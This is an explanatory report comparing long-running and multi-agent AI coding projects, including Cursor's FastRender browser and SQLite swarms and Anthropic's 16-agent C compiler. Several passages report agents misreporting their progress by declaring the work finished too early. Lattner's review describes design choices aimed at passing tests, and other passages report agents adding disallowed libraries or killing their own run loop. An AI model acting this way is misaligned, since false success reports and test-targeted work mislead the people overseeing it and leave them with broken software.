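Some kinds of help, such as shared memory, may become more valuable as models improve. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a Cognition employee recalls that earlier agents could stay on task for "maybe an hour" before drifting. This is a customer's testimonial, and Opus 4.6 had already kept building the music program for twice as long.

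### OneDayAgent: removing one remedy at a time

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar remedies on 104 everyday tasks and scored the results. One task is to revise a slide deck on the language of flowers using Wikipedia, include a new picture and delete one slide.

Their scaffold has a component for each of three problems. A planner splits the request into at most six subtasks, which run one after another, to reduce overload. A verifier compares the finished product with the original request to counter goal drift, and sends any defects to a repair stage. A memory system preserves intermediate results by shortening long web pages, compacting the history when the window is 90% full, and passing only each subtask's answer and files to the next. In the flower task, the subtask that should have edited the slides failed. The verifier found that the file was missing, and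 the repair stage produced it.

The researchers ran the system with splitting and checking switched on and off, using the same model, GLM-5.2, each time.

| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Average run time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor checking | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

Checking raised the score as much as splitting did but added only a fifth as much run time. Using both raised the score by five points and nearly doubled the run time, and the simplest version still did better than the full version on 12 tasks.

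Even these gains are doubtful. With checking only, the system repaired about four of the 104 products. If every repair had raised a score from zero to perfect, the average would have risen by 3.8 points. The repairs would have to be almost perfect to produce the reported rise of 3.3 points, so some of that rise is probably luck. The number of tasks that scored zero also fell by seven, which four repairs cannot explain. If luck can move the average by a point or two, the gain from splitting is also uncertain.

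Zheng and colleagues did not score a version of their system without memory, so the size of memory's benefit is unknown. They say that without it, tasks fail because the context overflows or the agent loses earlier results, which is plausible for the 35 tasks on which the system had to compact its history. Tasks with more compactions did not score lower, which agrees with Salle and colleagues' results for the stronger models.

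OneDayAgent limited its runs to two hours and reports no human completion times, so it provides no evidence about tasks that take a person a day. Its name refers to everyday life.

### Surviving a crash and staying correct

A run that lasts for days can also fail because a server restarts or a connection drops. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains how software can survive this by recording the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps, until it reaches the point where it stopped.

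Prakash gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The agent works in short bursts, and a person might need only an hour or two of working time for the same job. Prakash notes that "long horizon" in this sense differs from the benchmark figure.

Anthropic's hosted agents work similarly. The service keeps a full log of each session outside the software that runs the agent, so a replacement can read the log and resume from the last event. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) adds a stored inbox for agents that sleep until something happens. Without one, a crash can lose a message, and two messages that arrive together can start competing runs.

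The agent can also reread the log, so compaction no longer destroys anything permanently. But Salle and colleagues' agents did no better when they had their full history on disk. An agent has little reason to look for a rule that is missing from its summary.

Durable software saves an agent's mistakes along with its correct information. If the ordering agent reads a price per box as a price per item, it will still have the wrong price after every restart. A correct price can also become outdated if the supplier raises it while the agent waits. Prakash leaves these problems, and outcomes the agent never sees, to the design of the scaffold.

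Outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Progress files carry the same risk. If the bus company changes its timetable format on Wednesday, a session that reads "timetable reader: finished" will build on a part that no longer works, unless it first discovers the problem by running the site's tests on the latest files.

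## Cursor's planners and workers: a browser and a database

A single agent with outdated notes can reread the code before it starts, but when hundreds of agents change the same code at once, what one has just read may be wrong a minute later. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, ran into this problem in the winter of 2025–26, when it had agents write a web browser from scratch. It tried several ways of organising them before it settled on a hierarchy, and its engineer Wilson Lin described the failures in some detail.

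Cursor built the browser FastRender to study the agents, not to compete with Chrome. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lin chose a browser because it is extremely complex, but public standards specify what it has to do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

### From one agent to twenty equal ones

The project began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recalls asking Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser engine that could display pages without running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin then repeatedly told the agent to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its work, got stuck on difficult details, and stopped to announce success when the browser was far from finished.

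Cursor then had the agent map out the major jobs and how they depended on one another. People started an agent for each job and told any that stopped to keep going. The agents got through more work, but the browser was not much better, because the agents could not pass information to one another or comment on the project as a whole.

Cursor next changed the model. GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the scaffold could build a simple browser without JavaScript support. Cursor then turned to many agents for speed, because it expected a single agent to take far too long to build a complete engine. The agent that lost track ran on a different model from the team that later worked for a week, and Cursor reports no test of how far one GPT-5.2 agent could have gone with more time.

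In the first multi-agent design, all agents had equal rank. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a job and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it and unlock it afterwards, so that two agents couldn't claim the same job. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without locking it. Even when they used the lock correctly, most agents were left waiting. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January announcement, Lin wrote that twenty agents produced about as much as two or three. The February account gives the figure as one to three.

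Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the file at any time, but the system rejected an agent's change if another agent had altered the file since the first one read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard problems. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making a feature work from beginning to end.

A tally of output could have made this design look productive, because small changes are easy to count. Faster access to the file would not have fixed the design, because no agent was attempting the long part of the task.

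### Planner, executor and judge

Cursor next gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote down the approach and the expected results. An executor was solely responsible for carrying out the plan and started workers to do parts of it, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, because workers could concentrate on narrow jobs while one agent oversaw the whole task. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made in advance could not reflect what the workers discovered. Some agents went in unhelpful directions and could not correct course until the next round.

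To make the system more flexible, Cursor dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. To prevent plan drift, it used compaction, had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and gave them standing instructions to check whether their work still matched the goal. Cursor also removed the judge, since agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

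The executor then began to pause at random, start only a few narrow tasks, write code itself, leave workers' changes unmerged and declare the project finished too early. Lin blamed the number of its duties. It had to plan, explore, research, start workers, check on them, review and edit code, combine the results and judge whether the work was done. Reminders and fresh notes had not been enough to keep it on course.

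The final design completely separates planning from work. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When an area is large enough to divide, the planner starts a subplanner that takes over the area and can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report on the work done and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan. A worker on the bus website could use this report to tell its planner about the midnight rule. Planners keep receiving reports after they run out of tasks to assign, so they can respond with new tasks.

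During the interview with Willison, one machine's screen showed a hierarchy that had been running for almost 46 hours. Its agents worked only on CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks. Nine planners covered areas such as reading style sheets and deciding which style rule takes priority. Workers had finished 232 tasks and were working on another 111.

Cursor also removed an agent called the integrator, which checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. In January, Lin described a judge that ended each cycle, but according to the February account, Cursor had removed the judge before arriving at the final design.

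### A week of output

The system ran for about a week without human intervention. At its peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once, roughly 300 to a machine. They made ten million tool calls over the week and up to about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) an hour. A week at that rate would have produced 168,000 commits, but the whole project had fewer than 30,000 by late January, so that rate was not typical.

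Lin reported more than a million lines of code, while Cursor's chief executive claimed more than three million. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. The group, which sells software for analysing code, also calculated that people would need about 110 person-years to write this much code.

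That figure measures volume of output and is not a time horizon. It also depends on how economically the agents wrote.

### Whether the browser worked

Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous developer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn it into a runnable program. The attempt ended with 34 errors. embedding-shapes also checked the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly.

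At the peak rate, agents make 100 commits in six minutes, so this check may have covered only a short stretch of the work. Cursor had also chosen to allow small errors. When it required every commit to be correct, one typing mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents dropped their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin describes a small, constant rate of errors that other agents soon repair. But if something is nearly always broken, the project needs a final clean-up before anyone can use it. The announcement did not identify a version that had been cleaned up this way.

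Others did get the browser to run. In a forum thread started by embedding-shape, commenters described a developer who spent about two hours fixing errors and then found that some pages took a minute to load. Cursor soon added build instructions, which Willison (2026) followed to get a working window, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and Willison's own site were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. The browser could also show Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, but it could not run their JavaScript because an agent had switched off the unfinished JavaScript engine.

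FastRender worked as a basic page viewer, but its code was poor. Software Improvement Group gave it 1.3 stars out of five for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the group sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the software engineer Oliver Medhurst found it impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it "incredibly bloated", noting that Ladybird and Servo, two other browser engines, do much more with about a million lines each.

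### How much of it was original

Cursor's chief executive had said the engine was built from scratch, including the parts that read HTML (the language of web pages), arrange the page and run JavaScript. A forum user, nindalf, pointed out that the project used existing packages for reading HTML and CSS and for running JavaScript, and dismissed it as Servo "with extra steps".

Willison took the obvious faults in the displayed pages as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, but they did borrow a good deal. They used Skia to draw graphics, HarfBuzz to shape text, and a modified copy of Taffy for two common page layout methods. According to Stefan Todoran, a blogger whom Software Improvement Group quotes, the planning documents show that the agents also used Servo and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, as guides.

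Lin attributes the borrowing to instructions that did not specify what the agents had to write themselves. One agent needed a JavaScript engine to continue, but others had not finished the project's own, so it added an existing engine, QuickJS, intending it to be temporary. A later run began with a list of forbidden libraries, which Lin says fixed the problem.

The instructions had other gaps. When Cursor told the agents to implement the web standards, they spent time on obscure features that few sites use. They paid enough attention to speed only after Cursor added explicit requirements and time limits. Lin found that the instruction "generate many tasks" produced only a few tasks, while asking for 20 to 100 produced a much more ambitious plan. So nobody steered the agents during a run, but people learned from one run and rewrote the instructions for the next.

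### A browser from one agent and one person

The developer embedding-shape was annoyed enough by the publicity to build a rival browser. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took one person and a single Codex agent three days. The browser has 20,000 lines of Rust, the language Cursor's agents also used. It uses no outside Rust packages, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. It laid out Willison's site correctly, but an image was missing. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, embedding-shape describes using GPT-5.2, the same model as Cursor's swarm, and giving it a single file of requirements.

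If three million lines represent 110 person-years, then 20,000 lines represent about nine person-months. Yet both browsers could display simple pages. FastRender attempted far more of the web's standards, so the two are not equivalent, but their visible abilities differed much less than the estimates did.

The small browser shows that building a basic browser doesn't require a swarm of agents. It doesn't prove that a lone agent could have done the job unattended, because a skilled engineer steered it throughout. In a forum reply, Willison wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents are worthwhile.

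### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Cursor's second large test was better controlled. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how an improved swarm built a version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet.

Cursor graded the new database with a SQLite project test suite of millions of queries with known answers. The score is the share of queries the database answers correctly. The agents did not know the suite existed, so they could not tailor the code to it. After each run, people reviewed the code for cheating and checked that the agents had not built only the parts the tests cover.

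Cursor ran the old and new swarms with the same time budget and four combinations of models. In two, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or the cheaper Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the work. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned, and Cursor's inexpensive Composer 2.5 did the work.

After four hours, the new swarm's scores ranged from 73% to 85% and the old swarm's from 11% to 77%. The new swarm scored higher with every combination of models, and all four of its runs later passed the whole suite.

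The swarms differed much more in how the work went. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm's agents made conflicting changes so often that Cursor paused the run less than two hours in. That run had more merge conflicts than commits. A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file and somebody has to decide which version to keep.

| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours (Grok 4.5) | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
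| Merge conflicts (Grok 4.5) | More than 70,000 before the pause | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file (Grok 4.5) | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages (Grok 4.5) | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code (Fable 5 and Composer 2.5) | 64,305, passing 100% | 9,908, passing 100% |
| Lines of engine code (Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5) | 19,013, passing 97% | 4,645, passing 100% |

In a Rust project like this, each package is roughly one major component. The old swarm's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language programs use to query a database, because planners had duplicated one another's work.

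The old swarm also completed the job with Fable 5 as planner and nearly completed it with Opus 4.8. In those two cases, the new design mainly made the work faster and the code more compact. The old design's clearest outright failure was the Grok 4.5 run, which Cursor stopped early. If that run was also the one that scored 11%, the old design's lowest score came after less than half the allotted time.

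### Changes to the swarm

The new swarm has remedies for several kinds of collision. On the bus website, two planners, unaware of each other, might design incompatible ways to store times after midnight. Lin calls this "split-brain" design. Cursor fixed it by instructing planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy decide the same question.

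Planners that are aware of each other can also disagree. One may change a shared file to store 24:10 as text, and the other may change it back to minutes. Choosing one version of the file does not settle the disagreement. Agents therefore record each decision in a shared document, and any code that depends on the decision includes a reference to that document, which the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

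In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle merge conflicts themselves. By July, Cursor had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own, so it added a neutral agent that resolves ordinary conflicts on behalf of both sides. This restores part of the integrator's job without making every change pass through a single agent. Other teams of agents have the same difficulty. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites research in which simultaneous edits and merge conflicts remain a primary cause of failure.

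Many conflicts occurred in files that had grown very large because many agents had each added a little. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks further changes until another agent has split it into smaller ones.

Agents were also reluctant to change the core of the program, even when it needed changing. The new rules let an agent make such a change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and any agent that encounters the error finds the comment and updates its part. The compiler thus checks the code with little extra work and alerts other agents to the change.

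Cursor also added reviewers, some running on different models and some seeing more of the worker's history than others. No single reviewer catches every mistake, but they tend to miss different ones. The agents maintain a shared guide, which they get at the start of every run. Its length is limited, so they have to choose what to keep, and Cursor encourages them to record surprises.

Cursor made all these changes together and reports no run with any one of them removed, so the results support the combination but do not show which changes mattered. Lin suspects that the reviewers were a major reason for the code's quality.

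### Strong planners and cheap workers

The cheapest run in the SQLite experiment used Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5 to do the work. It cost about an eighth as much as the most expensive run, in which GPT-5.5 did both.

| | GPT-5.5 in both roles | Opus 4.8 planners, Composer 2.5 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| Everything else | $1,192 | $928 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |

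Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. The choice of worker model therefore determines most of the cost when both models are expensive. Lin argues that a large project needs the strongest model at only a few points, chiefly for the first division of the work and the main design decisions. After that, a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions.

The run with the better planner, Fable 5, cost substantially more than the run with Opus 4.8, however. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token, but it used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8. Vaguer instructions, a more ambitious design or luck could explain the difference, and one run is not enough to tell which. Cursor also did not test the same planner with both expensive and cheap workers, which would have isolated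 the saving from using cheaper workers.

Reaching the same score at a lower price is evidence of efficiency, not of a longer time horizon. Cheap workers might still let a fixed budget cover a longer project.

### What the SQLite result can establish

The SQLite task is much better evidence about long tasks than a line count or a hundred unrelated jobs would be, because SQLite's parts have to work together and the planners divided the work themselves. But nobody measured how long the task takes people, so it does not give a time horizon in hours.

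SQLite's specification is also unusually thorough. A company that wants a new program rarely has 835 pages describing exactly how it should behave. Because SQLite is an established product, the models had probably seen its code and many discussions of it in training, and withholding the files could not undo that.

A perfect score may not mean a complete database. The suite checks whether a database answers queries correctly, so it is a poor test of other qualities, such as whether data survive a power cut. The smallest engine that passed had fewer than six lines of code per page of the manual. Cursor's reviewers confirmed that the agents had built the system evenly, but outsiders have more reason to trust the query scores than the claim that the agents implemented the whole manual.

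The experiment's main comparison is between two hierarchies, so it cannot show that a hierarchy does better than one agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", graded the results informally and drew no conclusions about their quality, though it expected both to do well. These may not have been single agents. Lin presents the code from the solo Opus 4.8 run as the swarm's output, so "solo" may mean a swarm that used one model in both roles.

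The claim that the new design won with every combination also leaves out a model. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the swarm went into runaway spirals with it. Lin thinks the model follows strongly worded instructions more literally. Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. A hierarchy that suits one model may therefore need considerable adjustment for the next. Cursor, which sells coding agents, also chose both the task and the models for which it published results.

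### Cursor's explanation, and a test of it

Cursor hypothesizes that hierarchy helps more by limiting what each agent has to keep in context than by speeding up the work. Lin compares a large job to a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A lone agent fixing how a table cell wraps text also has to keep in mind the table, the rest of the page layout and the whole browser. It may focus so closely on the cell that it loses sight of the goal, or do the repair badly because it is concentrating on the goal.

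A hierarchy keeps details out of the planner's context window and lets each worker, which never plans, use its whole window for one narrow task. Lin suspects that the swarm can handle large projects more because of this division of context than because of parallel work. Neither of Cursor's experiments tests this, since they also changed models, instructions, reviewers and the amount of computation. Even with a hierarchy, the January system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

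In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) independently tested a similar idea. They had agents build whole programs in Codex, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents, and scored the results with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about one to five percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

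The gain was larger on some hard tasks, but often because the single agent stopped too early. On atlas, a task to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and a main agent with subagents passed 77%. When the researchers also told the single agent to try out a working copy of the original program thoroughly before writing anything and to check its own version against the results, it passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only two points.

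To test the effect of context, Lyu and colleagues kept agents working past the point where they would normally stop, for up to 20 hours of agent time. They compared one agent that continued its old conversation with a chain of agents that each took over the code with an empty context window. The chain made faster early progress on all three tasks and reached a clearly better final result on one. The single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code without improving it much.

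This supports the part of Cursor's hypothesis about uncluttered context, but a lone agent gets the same benefit from restarts. Teams had some other advantage in the longest runs, where they eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost unless their code broke. Their lead was clearest on the task where the single agent put nearly all its code in one file and the team divided its code into modules. Where the single agent also wrote modules, the gap was small or reversed.

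These long runs covered only three hard tasks. The researchers chose them because single agents had passed only about half the tests, which left subagents plenty of room to help. The arrangement was also looser than Cursor's, since the main agent could write code itself and the subagents all worked on the same files.

### A second browser, with one agent at a time

Senko Rašić, a software developer, started a browser project called SWB in early October 2026. He chose which websites the browser should display and left every technical decision to Claude (Rašić, 2026, *AI is building me a web browser*). The rules forbade copying code from other browsers or using finished engines, including JavaScript engines.

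At first, Claude ran many subagents in parallel. Although they worked on different features, they edited the same files and used up tokens resolving the conflicts. After a couple of days, the project seemed close to collapse. Rašić then told Claude to work on one feature at a time, with one agent at a time. Claude still uses subagents to keep each part's context small. Opus 5.5 does the hardest work, and cheaper Claude models do the rest.

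After seven weeks, Rašić uses SWB for everyday reading. It has about 400,000 lines of browser code, and its own JavaScript engine runs many sites, though not the more complex applications. On the BBC's site, SWB places all 2,745 page elements within two pixels of where Chromium places them. The work would have cost roughly $7,000 to $10,000 at normal prices, compared with the several million dollars estimated for FastRender.

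The models were most of a year newer than Cursor's, which may explain much of the difference, and Claude could compare its results with Chromium's at every step. Rašić has never read the code, so its quality is unknown. Even so, the project is a useful real-world example of Lin's suspicion that small contexts matter more than parallelism, because it kept contexts small while largely giving up parallel work.

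*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also found that nearly sequential work did well. It compared ten ways of organising agents on ten web projects from university courses. For the same project and model, the choice of organisation could change the score by more than 30 points out of 100. The best results came from pipelines, in which an architect, programmers and a tester hand the work on in turn.

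Ren and colleagues also conclude that heavy oversight by a manager makes results worse. In their tests on a messaging application, though, the difference in quality was small. Averaged over five models' best rounds, the managed teams scored 86 and the pipelines 87. The managed team cost far more with some models. With Opus 4.8, it scored 94 for $834, while the pipeline scored 91 for $214.

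## Sixteen agents without a manager: the C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, had 16 agents write a C compiler without a planner. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the demanding goal he gave the agents, which was to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. If agents of equal rank can meet that goal, a long project does not strictly need a hierarchy.

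### Coordination through a repository

Coding agents normally do part of a long job and then wait for a person to reply. Carlini's scaffold avoids this wait with a short script that starts a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ends. Every session gets the same instructions: break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the current piece, work out what to do next, and continue until the compiler is perfect. The loop is designed to run indefinitely, although one agent accidentally killed the program running it.

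All 16 agents ran Opus 4.6, and each worked on its own copy of the code in an isolated environment. To claim a job, an agent added a text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement", and sent it to the central repository. If two agents claimed the same job, Git, the program that manages the repository, forced the second to pick another. An agent that finished a job merged the others' changes with its own, sent the result to the repository and deleted its claim. The script then started a new session with an empty context window.

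The agents had no other way to message each other. They usually took the "next most obvious" problem, and when stuck on a bug they often kept a list of failed approaches in the repository. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them. Cursor had found that agents of equal rank waited for access to one locked file and avoided hard problems. Carlini's agents may have done better because they had a separate file for each job and a supply of failing tests to work on.

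Carlini himself divided some of the work among the agents by assigning them roles. He told one to merge duplicate code, because models often rewrite functions that already exist. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the documentation and the overall design.

### What two weeks of work produced

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. They read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Even if all 16 worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. The two-week run was therefore a series of many short sessions, linked by the code and notes in the repository.

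The agents wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust that can build a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used no code packages beyond Rust's standard library.

The compiler still relies on GCC, a free compiler in use since 1987, for some steps. A computer with an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs, starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands this stage to GCC. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

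The compiled programs are slow. Carlini reports that they are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found a better result on one program, a simulator of a simple theoretical computer. It ran 2.76 times slower than when compiled by GCC with standard optimisations, but 12% faster than when compiled by GCC with none.

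The SQLite database did far worse in harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC*, which compared Claude's compiler with GCC on identical machines. According to daily.dev's summary, SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than when built with GCC, partly because Claude's compiler kept moving values out of the processor's fast registers and into memory. The compiler also compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the kernel then failed to link. Carlini did get a working kernel, so the configurations may have differed, or the versions, since the agents kept changing the compiler after the announcement.

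### Lattner's review of the code

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He considers this a milestone because the agents kept a consistent structure across many subsystems instead of only writing functions that worked in isolation.

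The first major commit set out nearly the whole basic architecture, and the major subsystems have detailed design documents. This helps explain how the agents managed without a planner. Textbooks divide a compiler into standard stages, such as reading the source code, building an intermediate form of the program, improving it and generating machine code. Once that division was in the repository, an agent could work on one stage and use the documents to see how it had to fit with the others. Agents of equal rank would have less to agree on in a project with no customary structure.

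Lattner found nothing new in the design. In his view, LLVM and GCC were clearly in the model's training data, and Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Cutting off the internet could not prevent that, as with Cursor's SQLite project. Lattner does not consider learning from earlier compilers cheating, since he learned from GCC when he built his own. But it makes the project weaker evidence about long tasks that have no earlier examples to learn from.

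His main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. He expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suites, and he sees the faults users have reported as confirmation. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, gives an example of a different weakness. The compiler accepts a program that GCC rejects for mismatched data types. A test suite containing only valid programs could not expose this fault.

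### Human-built tests

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that let agents work out what to do next. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs, watched for the agents' mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them.

Carlini also adapted the tests to the agents' limitations. A test program that prints thousands of lines fills the context window, so Carlini's printed only a few lines and saved the rest in a file. It put each error message on one line with the word ERROR so an agent could search for it. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different sample, but its own sample stayed the same, so it could notice when a test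 that used to pass began to fail. If the samples are independent, sixteen 10% samples together cover about 81% of the tests, but an agent could still break something outside its own sample without noticing.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded with a system that tested new commits automatically and enforced the results more strictly, so that a new change could not undo working code. In the arithmetic of compounding errors, this kind of checking makes split tasks succeed, and here it did not depend on an agent in charge.

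A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and step in when all the agents got stuck. Carlini's account supports the objection. No one wrote code alongside the agents, but the project depended on someone who knew what a correct compiler does and noticed when the tests stopped checking for it. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes much the same experience with Codex. Early progress was slow because the agents' environment was underspecified, and engineers spent most of their effort breaking goals into smaller pieces and supplying whatever the agents lacked.

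### Why sixteen agents stalled on the kernel

Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different small program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile.

This progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the kernel. Carlini describes compiling it as "one giant task". The kernel works or fails as a whole, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, and sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

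A planner could have stopped the agents from overwriting one another by giving the bug to a single agent. The other 15 would then have had nothing to do on the kernel, since nobody could see the next bug until the first was fixed. To use all 16, someone had to find a way to expose many bugs at once.

GCC already compiles the kernel correctly, so Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the fault was among those files, and the agent could move some back to GCC and try again. Halving the selection each time would find a single bad file among 2,844 in about 12 builds.

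Random selection also gave the agents different problems. Suppose 30 of the files exposed bugs and each agent tested a random 5% of all the files. Each agent would test 1.5 of those 30 on average, and any two agents would share one only about 7% of the time. Each agent could therefore fix its own bug without waiting for the others.

Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. The 2,844 files form about four million pairs, too many to test one by one. Carlini used delta debugging, which starts with a large set of files that fails and repeatedly removes files as long as the failure remains. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides that uses the experiment as an example, explains that ordinary halving can miss such faults because the two files may end up in different halves, and then both halves pass.

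The slides draw a general rule from the episode: "Parallelism follows separability; it does not manufacture it." Here a person made the work separable by using a reference compiler that had taken decades to mature, and that compiler also served as the verifier. The experiment had no planner agent, so it is unknown whether one would have thought of comparing the compilers. A strong model might well suggest it today, but someone writing a new kind of program usually has no finished version to compare it with.

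*When Parallelism Pays Off*, a June 2026 paper, compared several ways of dividing coding projects among agents and found that a poor division can lower the share of tests the code passes. On the more complex projects, Claude Code's own agent teams were the fastest and cheapest but passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than an arrangement that worked through the project in sequence. The paper's system, Co-Coder, starts work on a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready, and it improved speed, cost and pass rate together. Co-Coder is software, so a person need not divide the work. Results on individual projects varied widely between runs.

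### What the model contributed

Carlini has used the same project to test every model in the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 could compile the kernel.

This is good evidence that the model mattered a great deal. The size of the effect is unclear, because Carlini does not say whether the earlier models had the same number of agents, budget and tests. He wrote the GCC comparison test when the agents stalled on the kernel. Giving Opus 4.5 that test and another $20,000 would have helped separate the new model's contribution from that of the improved scaffold.

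The C compiler project did not compare the team with a single copy of Opus 4.6 running in the same loop, with the same fresh contexts, notes and tests. At the same rate of work, a lone agent would have needed about 32 weeks to use as many sessions as the 16 agents did in two. Orchestration would then have greatly reduced run time, but that is not evidence that the team could do something a lone agent could not. The results could also have differed, because a lone agent has no merge conflicts, while a team's members may notice different faults.

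The closest controlled evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose long-running tasks included rebuilding a compiler for the programming language Solidity. They ran single agents in a chain, each starting fresh, which is much like running Carlini's loop with one agent. The chains made faster early progress, which suggests that the restarts were part of what made Carlini's scaffold effective.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining faults but did not fully succeed, because repairs and new features kept breaking what already worked. He concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. This suggests that adding sessions and agents cannot extend the length of task indefinitely, though better tests might have raised the limit, as they had on the kernel.

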